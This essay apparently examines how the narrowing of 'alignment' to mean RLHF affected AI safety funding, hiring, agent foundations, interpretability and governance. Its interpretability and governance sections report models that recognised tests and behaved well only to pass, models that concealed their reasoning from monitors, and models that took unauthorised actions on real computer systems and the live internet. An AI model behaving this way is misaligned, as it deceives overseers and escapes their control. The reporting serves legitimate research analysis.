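David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar, opposed the September plan. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted to keep AI companies in check through product liability rather than a system of official approval. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. That could work well for a chatbot that defames someone, but an irreversible catastrophe may leave nobody to sue. Someone who thought alignment was about chatbots' manners might therefore find liability sufficient. But Sacks did not link his preference to a definition of alignment, and a general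 dislike of regulation would explain it just as well.

Sacks's objections also bear on the last step in Christiano's reasoning, from resentment of inoffensive chatbots to hostility towards work on catastrophic risk. If that resentment had led to hostility, Sacks would have been likely to express it, since he advised the president who signed the order against "woke AI". But in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he gave a different reason for his objections, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

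## Effects on funding and recruitment

Grants and jobs are a more direct test of the word's influence than laws, because whoever pays for research has to state what they want. The claim to test is a causal one: because "alignment" came to mean chatbot fine-tuning, money and people went to fine-tuning and away from other work. If that happened, the record should show:

- grant programmes that define alignment as fine-tuning, or turn away people with other methods
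- a fall after 2022 in the share of money that went to other work
- a larger fall among funders and employers who used the narrow meaning than among those who kept the wider one
- newcomers who set out to work on alignment and ended up in fine-tuning because they had heard of nothing else

Even if the share of funding for other alignment work fell, that would not show that fine-tuning took money from it. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, half of it on fine-tuning, and then grows to $400 million, with $300 million for fine-tuning. The share for other work has halved, from 50% to 25%, but the amount has doubled, from $50 million to $100 million. Fine-tuning took money from other work only if some of the extra $250 million would otherwise have gone there. If companies spent that money to improve their chatbots, they probably would not have spent it on other alignment work instead.

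### Rival causes

Four other developments happened while the narrow meaning of "alignment" spread, and any of them could have affected funding or recruitment even if the word's meaning had not changed.

| Rival cause | Likely effect | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The boom after ChatGPT | More spending on AI work of every kind | Other research grows as well |
| The collapse of the FTX Future Fund | Fewer grants for independent researchers | Its own grantees lose most, whatever they call their work |
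| Shorter expected timelines | A preference for work on existing models over slow theory | Funders give the timetable as their reason |
| Companies' need for fine-tuning | More jobs and better pay for people who know RLHF | Employers ask for RLHF by name |

The FTX Future Fund, a charity that supported work on risks from AI, collapsed in November 2022 along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. Independent researchers lost a funder just as companies were about to want more people who could train chatbots, and some could have changed jobs without thinking about the word "alignment" at all. Pollard (2026) writes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Bankman-Fried's 25-year sentence for fraud also hurt the reputation of effective altruism, the movement to give where money does the most good, which has long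 supported work on AI risk.

Expected timelines are the best documented of the four. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that the funder's head of grants in these areas now expects AI powerful enough to transform society sooner than before, partly because of coding agents and AI companies' fast-growing revenue. One Coefficient Giving team now plans only for such AI arriving within a few years.

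Companies would have hired people to do fine-tuning whatever it was called, since a base model makes a poor product. But commercial pressure need not favour fine-tuning alone. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability (the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings) in-house, instead of leaving it to its new charitable fund, because the work has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit.

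### What grant programmes counted as alignment

In 2017, before ChatGPT, a small programme offered $120,000 for work on alignment, which it defined as Christiano did in *AI alignment topics*. He expected the money to go to subjects outside the usual research in machine learning, or to people with unusual backgrounds. He also required "differential progress", meaning that a project had to advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general. A method that mainly made a chatbot more useful would have had trouble meeting that condition.

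OpenAI's first large call for grant proposals, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, came on 14 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT. It describes current alignment much as a tutorial might: "Today, we align AI systems to ensure they are safe using" RLHF. The rest of the call explains why RLHF may stop working. If a superhuman model writes a million lines of complicated code, people will not be able to judge reliably whether the code is safe to run, so their ratings won't be much use. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped to set up the programme, said the same day that RLHF "works great for today's models" but that superhuman ones would need new approaches, according to For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*.

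OpenAI wanted research on how strong models generalise from weak supervision, on interpretability, and on using AI to help people evaluate other AI. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to laboratories, non-profits and individuals, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. The call lists Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a partner. At least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation, according to a comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*.

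Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed on 15 April 2025, questions RLHF more openly. It warns that a capable enough system could subvert the method by exploiting flaws in the reward or deceiving its overseers. One of its 21 research areas is how models trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores. Others include monitoring a model's internal activity, finding out whether models can hide dangerous abilities, and the theory of why models generalise well or badly.

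But the foundation marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites and said it would set a high bar for three: more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. The high bar is in tension with the foundation's statement elsewhere in the call that aligning superhuman systems seems to require fundamental research towards "a more principled theory" of how AI behaves. A philosopher or a mathematician with an unfamiliar idea could reasonably have felt discouraged. As a partial explanation, the foundation said that the list leans towards subjects its grant evaluators already knew. That preference favours experiments on language models, and most of the favoured experiments are meant to find ways in which fine-tuned models still go wrong.

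The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funded the widest range of work. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from its Alignment Project and highlighted three. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. AISI chose these three to show the range of its grants, so they may not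 be typical of the 60, but none of them aims to collect better ratings of chatbot answers.

The largest single award went to Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring progress and computing needs. Resolution calls RLHF "today's primary alignment technique" when it describes a founder's career, but it aims to find a principled reason to believe that good behaviour in training and tests will carry over to situations people cannot easily control. It plans to combine experiments with learning theory, game theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decisions in idealised agents.

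A smaller programme comes closer to what the causal claim predicts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. One of its suggestions is to fine-tune models to get better at defending computer systems without getting much better at attacking them. Recipients will probably do some fine-tuning, but that is because the grants are credits for a fine-tuning service, and the company calls the work "safety research".

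| Date | Funder | What alignment or misalignment means | Sum | Did work other than fine-tuning qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano | Building AI that robustly advances human interests | About $120,000 | Yes, mostly from outside ordinary machine learning |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | How people can steer and trust systems much smarter than they are | $10 million | Yes, including interpretability |
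| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Misaligned systems pursue goals nobody gave them and may harm people | About $40 million | Yes, including some theory |
| July 2025 onwards | AI Security Institute | AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control | Over £27 million | Yes, from mathematics to economics |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | Good behaviour that carries over to situations people cannot easily control | Up to $160 million | Yes, with theory at the centre |
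| August 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | One topic within safety research, on how alignment fails | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | In principle, but the credits are for fine-tuning |

The OpenAI and Open Philanthropy figures are what each planned to spend when it asked for applications, while the figure for the AI Security Institute (AISI) is for awards it has made. When it announced the grants, AISI said another round would open in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

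None of these funders defined alignment as fine-tuning, and OpenAI and Open Philanthropy both named RLHF as a method that might fail on more capable systems. The first prediction therefore fails for public calls for proposals. However, these calls are a biased sample, because a company that wants a better chatbot hires engineers instead of publishing a call, and lists of grants don't include its budget for them.

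### Where the largest sums went

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including the $352 million it committed in August, which was slightly more than in all of 2025.

It is harder to say how much of this went to each kind of research. A LessWrong analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* counted $28 million in technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarking. That would leave about $9 million for everything else. The foundation's own figure of $168 million covers a much broader set of grants, so the percentage may not hold for the whole. If it is roughly right, other research faced strong competition for money that year from work on testing models rather than tuning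 them.

The large grants of 2026 don't favour a single method either. Redwood Research, a laboratory known for studying models that pretend to be aligned, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. Resolution's grant stands out most when compared with earlier funding for theory-minded groups. In November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million over two years for the Alignment Research Center, which worked on alignment methods that might scale to future systems, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. Resolution's grant could be 128 times as large. Two grants don't establish a trend, and the gap partly reflects the higher cost of computing and senior staff. Still, Resolution's grant was its funder's largest for AI safety and went to ambitious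 alignment research, which counts against the view that the narrow meaning of "alignment" deprived such research of funding.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, lists the other large donors. Its forecasts for the year include $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic. Many of these are guesses. The Longview figure is half a year's grants doubled. The bulletin also credits Coefficient Giving with $400 million for 2025, about $50 million more than the funder reports.

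The donors' categories may matter more than the amounts they give. The OpenAI Foundation files this work under "AI resilience", alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic's priorities are preventing misuse, AI welfare, and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Coefficient Giving refers to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding". If donors do not sort proposals by whether they count as "alignment", a change in the word's meaning can have only a limited effect on what they fund.

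The AI boom may bring much more money. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Pollard reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth about $112 billion at that price. One per cent of this would be more than $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and the foundation gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

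It is uncertain how much of Anthropic employees' donations will go to AI research of any kind. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and the charities hoping for donations include ones that fight poverty and protect wild animals. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outsiders' ability to scrutinise AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. A market crash could therefore harm this research more than any definition of "alignment" could.

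### Who got hired, and for what

Nathan Lambert gives the most suggestive testimony about jobs. In *"AI alignment" and uncalibrated discourse on AI*, published in Interconnects in early 2023, he recalled that established researchers from other fields had asked him "what's up with this alignment thing" when he interviewed for jobs the year before. They asked because they knew that he worked on reinforcement learning, where much of the talk about alignment took place. He had no good answer. Soon afterwards, people were pointing to him as the right person to do RLHF, also because he worked on reinforcement learning.

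Lambert's story is good evidence that ChatGPT made his training valuable, which is the commercial explanation. It also looks like the narrowing of "alignment" in a single career, because a puzzling question about the future had turned into a skill that employers wanted. But those employers asked for RLHF by name, so they did not need to confuse it with anything, and they would have wanted him just as much if nobody had ever called the method alignment. He did not abandon another line of alignment research either, since his field was reinforcement learning all along. In the same post, he defines alignment broadly as the problem of capturing human values, however messy, in advanced computer systems.

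Team names do not show the meaning of "alignment" steadily narrowing to RLHF either. OpenAI's "Alignment Team" made InstructGPT, so in 2022 a job seeker could reasonably have expected alignment work there to mean improving a product with RLHF. In 2023, however, the Superalignment project recruited people to prepare for systems on which RLHF might fail, and told applicants that they needed no experience of alignment. AISI's alignment team ran a programme that paid economists. Resolution advertises for research scientists and research engineers, titles that specify no method, and applicants have to read the description to learn that theorists are welcome.

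Training programmes can also influence a field, though less obviously. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1 million for the programme, known as ARENA, in 2025. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment. Its graduates could use these skills to fine-tune chatbots, work on interpretability or test models, but the skills are less useful for proving theorems about idealised agents or drafting a treaty. Recruiting mainly through engineering courses will therefore bring many engineers into the field, however its members define "alignment".

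Senior people are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the limits on new organisations. One organisation's hiring can therefore leave another short of staff. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and admits that it may worsen the shortage by competing for the same founders. It also does not plan to take on people who still need much mentoring, and worries about the effect on their prospects.

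AI companies also compete for these people and can offer them far more money. Resolution promises pay well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, but says it will not match the shares that leading companies give their staff. Pollard expects many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees to become millionaires as they sell their shares. Pay is an obvious reason for a researcher to leave a small institute for a company, and a theory about the meaning of "alignment" adds little to that explanation.

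The work those researchers do after they arrive may be better evidence for the causal claim. Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so this is an informed opinion, although it also helps to justify a new and expensive organisation. If they are right, work has become less varied since the years when Christiano was looking for projects outside ordinary machine learning. Resolution attributes this to the pull of urgent work that companies want done before superintelligence arrives, which is the timelines explanation again. Experimental work also covers much more than fine-tuning, including interpretability and most safety tests.

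Counting alignment researchers would not settle whether the narrow meaning has affected funding or recruitment, because the count depends on the definition. An engineer who runs RLHF at a chatbot company is an alignment researcher if alignment means a stage of training, but is doing product work if it means the problem of superintelligence. The narrow meaning therefore makes the field look larger even when no one has changed jobs, and a donor who relied on such a count might conclude that plenty of people already work on superintelligence. This harm is more plausible than theorists being drawn into fine-tuning, though it would take interviews with donors to find out whether it has happened.

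### Did a vaguer word bring people in?

The confusion may also have helped, because a word that covers everything from polite chatbots to human survival gives many institutions a reason to contribute. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines alignment as "making sure AI acts as intended", a goal hardly anyone could oppose, and connects it with new jobs and better public services. At the launch of the Alignment Project, the UK government had argued that solving alignment would remove lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. A finance ministry can support that argument without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

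The coalition behind the UK's AI alignment project grew quickly. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among the first backers, and notes that the White House had called for similar funding the week before. OpenAI later added £5.6 million, or $7.5 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company wanted to support independent work, including conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies. Microsoft and others also joined, and the total rose from £15 million to £27 million.

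AISI received more than 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries. Some of that interest must be due to the money, an average of about £450,000 a project, and nobody can tell how many would have applied for the same sum under a narrower title. An economist at Yale, however, is unlikely to answer an advertisement for RLHF research. AISI funded about one application in thirteen, but the rejected applicants had also thought about how their subject might apply to alignment.

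RLHF's success may have helped recruit people to other work. It gave funders a familiar example of how companies align chatbots now, which they could use to explain why the method may fail on more capable systems. Resolution expects Irving's part in establishing RLHF to help it attract first-rate theorists, because the work earned him a scientific reputation. Daniel Murfet, another of its founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment theory. Twelve days after first discussing the idea, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

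Because "alignment" is a vague word, people can attach it to whatever they were already doing. Christiano tried to prevent this in 2017 with the condition about differential progress. In 2025, Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to two dangers: systems near human level that develop goals of their own, and safety methods that fail on systems far beyond human level. Both tests would exclude a project that only made a chatbot more pleasant, without requiring anyone to agree on what "alignment" means.

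## Effects on agent foundations, interpretability and governance research

Among agent foundations, interpretability and AI governance, only agent foundations clearly lost ground after 2022, and it has since recovered a little. Interpretability grew quickly, although two leading teams gave up its most ambitious goal. Governance gained government institutes and its own research community, even as Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names. These differences suggest that the narrow meaning of "alignment" did not by itself lower the standing of everything outside fine-tuning.

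Teams whose work was called alignment also lost people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures that August, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the development of PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. A closed team or a resignation is therefore weak evidence that a company had stopped counting someone's work as alignment.

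### Agent foundations

RLHF changes the model whose answers the raters judged, but it gives no guarantee about a successor that model might help build. Agent foundations researchers want to know when an agent that could rewrite itself would keep a safety property, such as letting people switch it off. Abram Demski, who worked on this at MIRI, calls it the "tiling agents" problem, and *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) also describes it as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. An agent cannot predict in detail what a successor as clever as itself will do, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

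A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It cannot check the successor's future actions one at a time. It needs a general principle that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. Since the two share their axioms, the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out for any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. With □P standing for "the axioms prove P", it runs:

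if the axioms prove (□P → P), then the axioms prove P

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to an agent approving a successor that uses the same axioms. An agent that could prove "if my axioms prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, so its axioms would be worthless. The agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

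The theorem does not apply directly to chatbots, because language models do not act only on proofs. Demski is interested in the conditions for trust more generally, including when people can justifiably trust an AI. Ratings of a model's present answers would not settle that question, because they do not cover the successor's actions.

Work on agent foundations began to decline well before ChatGPT. MIRI made it its focus in 2013, then moved its main effort to an engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed". MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022 and did not try to expand it.

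In October 2023 MIRI (2023) announced a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and said that technical research was "no longer our top priority". A strategy update the following January (MIRI 2024) ranked research third, behind persuading governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people and explaining the danger to the public. Bourgon gave two main reasons for the change. Hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time had fallen, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, and the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI thought they would. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

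MIRI's reasons for giving up on theory do not include the meaning of "alignment". The closest is a complaint that the field had mostly worked on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties". That complaint is about which problems researchers chose, though a looser use of "alignment" may have made it easier to count those problems as alignment. MIRI's leaders had always used the term broadly, so they can hardly have given up on theory because they thought alignment meant RLHF. ChatGPT affected their decision by making powerful AI seem closer and politicians more willing to listen.

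Some MIRI staff disagreed with the new priorities. In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. One reader thought MIRI had given up too early. This reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, much as nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest. The reader thought the field lacked new concepts and could get them quickly if more people with different assumptions tried.

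The team left at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior leaders considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella but decided against it. Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work for more than a month, had no grant yet, and had opened a page where readers could fund his research with monthly subscriptions. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of subscribers at the highest level then available to earn a salary.

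Commenters on the newsletter in which MIRI (2024) announced the split asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not support the research the pause was meant to allow. Someone from MIRI answered that its leaders had too little hope for agent foundations in particular, but that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and might sponsor more. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the closure but dropped it after talking with the team and deciding that the researchers would be better off raising their own money outside an organisation that expected little from them. A third commenter thought that independence would attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics.

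Funding came slowly, and AFFINE, a network set up on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, got only relatively small grants at first. In its December message to supporters, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". By 2026 funding had improved. Vanessa Kosoy's theory group, CoRAL, has funding until about the end of 2027 from British public bodies and Open Philanthropy, according to ALTER (2026), the Israeli non-profit that employs her. Resolution's large grant also covers agent foundations. So funders who used "alignment" in its wide sense paid for some theory after MIRI had stopped doing so, but no team of the same kind has replaced the old one.

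### Interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computations a trained network performs. Their strongest practical argument against judging a model by its behaviour alone came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

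Raters who saw those answers would have had no reason to mark them down. A team under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic looked instead at Sonnet 4.5's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in those numbers that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. With this awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

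Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* retells this case as a model for the field, but cautions that changing a model's activations can have side effects, so researchers have to check that the new behaviour comes from the loss of awareness and not from damage. The same caution applies to the 8%. The subtraction was also incomplete. The 8% shows that the original 0% was misleading, but it does not establish the true rate.

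Interpretability grew while the narrow meaning of "alignment" was spreading. In January 2024 Anthropic said that a larger team gave it the capacity to pursue more priorities, and in April its *Circuits Updates* called mechanistic interpretability "a small field, although growing quite quickly" and advertised for staff. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had authors from AI companies, small non-profits and universities, including Harvard, MIT and King's College London. They included Stephen Casper, who led the survey of RLHF's limitations, and Jeff Wu, an author of the InstructGPT paper, so some of the people who knew RLHF best evidently did not think it was the only work to be done.

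Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that in 2025 the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked full-time on reverse-engineering neural networks, which is only one branch of interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and that Sam Altman took a particular interest in the research of Nick Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI.

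Goodfire sells interpretability as a remedy for developers' limited insight into what post-training changes inside a model. Its example is the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which made the chatbot flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update but learned of the problem only from users after release. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that post-training and tests of outputs had given OpenAI "little insight into what they were actually changing inside the model". Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument, and more varied tests of the chatbot's answers might also have caught the flattery.

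#### Doubts about the ambitious version

Shallow Review lists eight critiques of reverse engineering, and one critique's title includes the claim that a large part of the work "may be doomed". The most influential critique came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which said at the end of 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work on whatever seemed most useful for making advanced AI go well. Nanda, the team's leader, presented the change to other researchers in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

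Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each feature would mean something to a person, such as "this text is in French". DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on the method and measured success by how accurately a given number of features could reproduce the original activations. The scores improved, but the team could not say how much a smaller error mattered, because nobody knew how small it had to be.

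DeepMind's team learned more from tests with a practical goal. It had predicted that a classifier built from autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did no better than the simple subtraction at suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. They were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal researchers had hidden in a model. The team now recommends trying the simplest method first and judging it on a proxy task, a test on present models that should track progress on a real problem. It warns that proxies can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit plans to lie would get an excellent score but miss strategic deception.

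The team was asked, in effect, whether its new work should still be called "mechanistic interpretability", and it said no. It wrote that "Semantics are unimportant here" and that it did not much care what anyone called the team. Although the remark is not about the word "alignment", it is the clearest statement from any of the three fields that researchers should not let a label determine their work.

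#### Lindsey's note

Anthropic's interpretability team made the same shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, but over the previous year had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

He argues in part that other ways of checking a model are getting worse. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to understand what it is doing. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring a model's activations could catch what its written reasoning leaves out.

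Anthropic also has a use for interpretability that it did not have in 2022, because it now has to account in public for things its models have done. After Claude models broke into real computer systems, Lindsey's team helped investigate what the models had been "thinking" and what in their situation had prompted them to do it.

Lindsey's other reason, the one most relevant to RLHF, is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. "Alignment" here means a kind of training, much as it does in the lecture slides. Although he uses the word this narrowly, Lindsey treats the weakness of that training as a reason for more interpretability research, since researchers need to predict what a given round of training will do.

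Anthropic's *Alignment* assigns the alignment team two main jobs: training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and testing and overseeing the result. Interpretability belongs to a separate team, which has gained new responsibilities. This also suggests that being outside "alignment" doesn't lower a subject's standing, since Anthropic would be a likely place to see that effect.

### Governance

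RLHF affects only models whose developers choose to use it and use it well. Governance research covers everyone else, including companies that cut corners and governments that order them to. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to restrict dangerous AI across borders. Governments could build it before agreeing that they need it, then use it to halt the most advanced AI development if they later decided to.

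Such an agreement would require each country to know what the others were doing with their AI chips, and MIRI's governance researchers study how inspectors might verify this. Better model training cannot substitute for that knowledge. One critic pointed out a gap in the plan in the discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter. If only the United States shut down its projects, other countries could hire the researchers, so unless a halt was nearly complete, it might mostly move the work elsewhere.

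No government had an AI safety institute in 2022. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

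Neither of the old names included "alignment", so the narrowing of that word's meaning cannot explain why the names changed. "Safety" had become a political liability, and by then it could refer to anything from bioweapons to offensive jokes. Yudkowsky had objected to this breadth a year earlier. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) quotes him telling the news site Semafor that there should be "different names" for stopping AI from killing everyone and for getting banks' AI to make fair loans. The British government made nearly the same distinction for its own reasons.

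The British institute did more on alignment after it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. It launched the Alignment Project five months later, and its tests of companies' models also produced evidence about alignment. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test, in which the testers had switched off the usual safeguards and deliberately given the model internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed this case and three similar incidents of its own to poor operational security and two "alignment issues": motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

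At least one company cut back its governance work. In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI, which disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had advised and led. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI and capitalism, described his departure as one of a series among OpenAI's safety-minded staff. OpenAI's superalignment team also ended that year, so the closures were not limited to teams without "alignment" in their names.

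MIRI built up a Technical Governance Team as it parted with its theorists. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the team had six papers accepted at a workshop on technical AI governance at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences for the engineers who build AI models. In September MIRI published reading lists and advice for newcomers to technical governance, which suggests that it expects people to enter the subject directly rather than through alignment.

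Most governance researchers do not seem to count their work as alignment, so they had little to lose when the term's meaning narrowed. MIRI's strategy update treats policy and alignment research as separate objectives, and one of its staff sorted possible projects into a grid with one column for alignment and another for everything else. Testing is harder to place because Anthropic assigns it to its alignment team, Britain treats it as security work, and at a machine-learning conference it could count as technical governance.

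### Why the three lines fared differently

The people involved offer several explanations, each implying a different pattern. The table lists the attempt to fully understand neural networks separately from interpretability work on current models, because the two turned out differently.

| Explanation | Agent foundations | Complete reverse engineering | Interpretability for present models | Governance |
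|---|---|---|---|---|
| The narrow meaning alone | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Whether results came | Falls | Falls | Rises | No clear prediction |
| Usefulness to companies | Falls | Falls | Rises | Falls inside companies |
| Urgency | Falls | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| What happened | Fell, then partly recovered | Fell at two leading teams | Rose | Rose, but not at OpenAI |

Urgency is the explanation that fits best. Soares and Yudkowsky lost faith in agent foundations because they thought time was short, and they turned to policy for the same reason. DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives special weight to the chance that powerful AI is two to five years away. But the team also says quick feedback would be worth having even if such AI were 20 years away, so urgency is not its only reason. Urgency also doesn't explain the recent grants for theory,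 unless funders now have enough money to support slow work as well as fast work.

Disappointing results account for both declines, but MIRI and DeepMind judged their results by different standards. DeepMind's researchers could point to failed predictions, such as the one about classifiers. A theorist can work for years without such a test, which the commenter who brought up the ether would call normal just before a breakthrough. An employee who defended MIRI's record during a fundraiser (2025) still thought the Agent Foundations team had plainly been worth backing at the time.

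Commercial usefulness explains why Anthropic and OpenAI want interpretability, and perhaps why OpenAI did without a team on readiness. It cannot explain MIRI's decision, because MIRI sells nothing. Leike, in his complaint about shiny products, blamed commercial pressure for the neglect of alignment itself.

These patterns are easier to see now than they would have been in 2022, and three fields are too few to test four explanations properly. The comparison does rule out the claim that the narrow meaning alone set back all work outside fine-tuning. The word may still have added to agent foundations' difficulties. Theorists had called their work alignment from the start and had no other well-known name for it, while interpretability and governance each had their own. A young mathematician who looked up "alignment" in 2024 and found a lesson on reward models might never have learned that MIRI's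 old problems existed.

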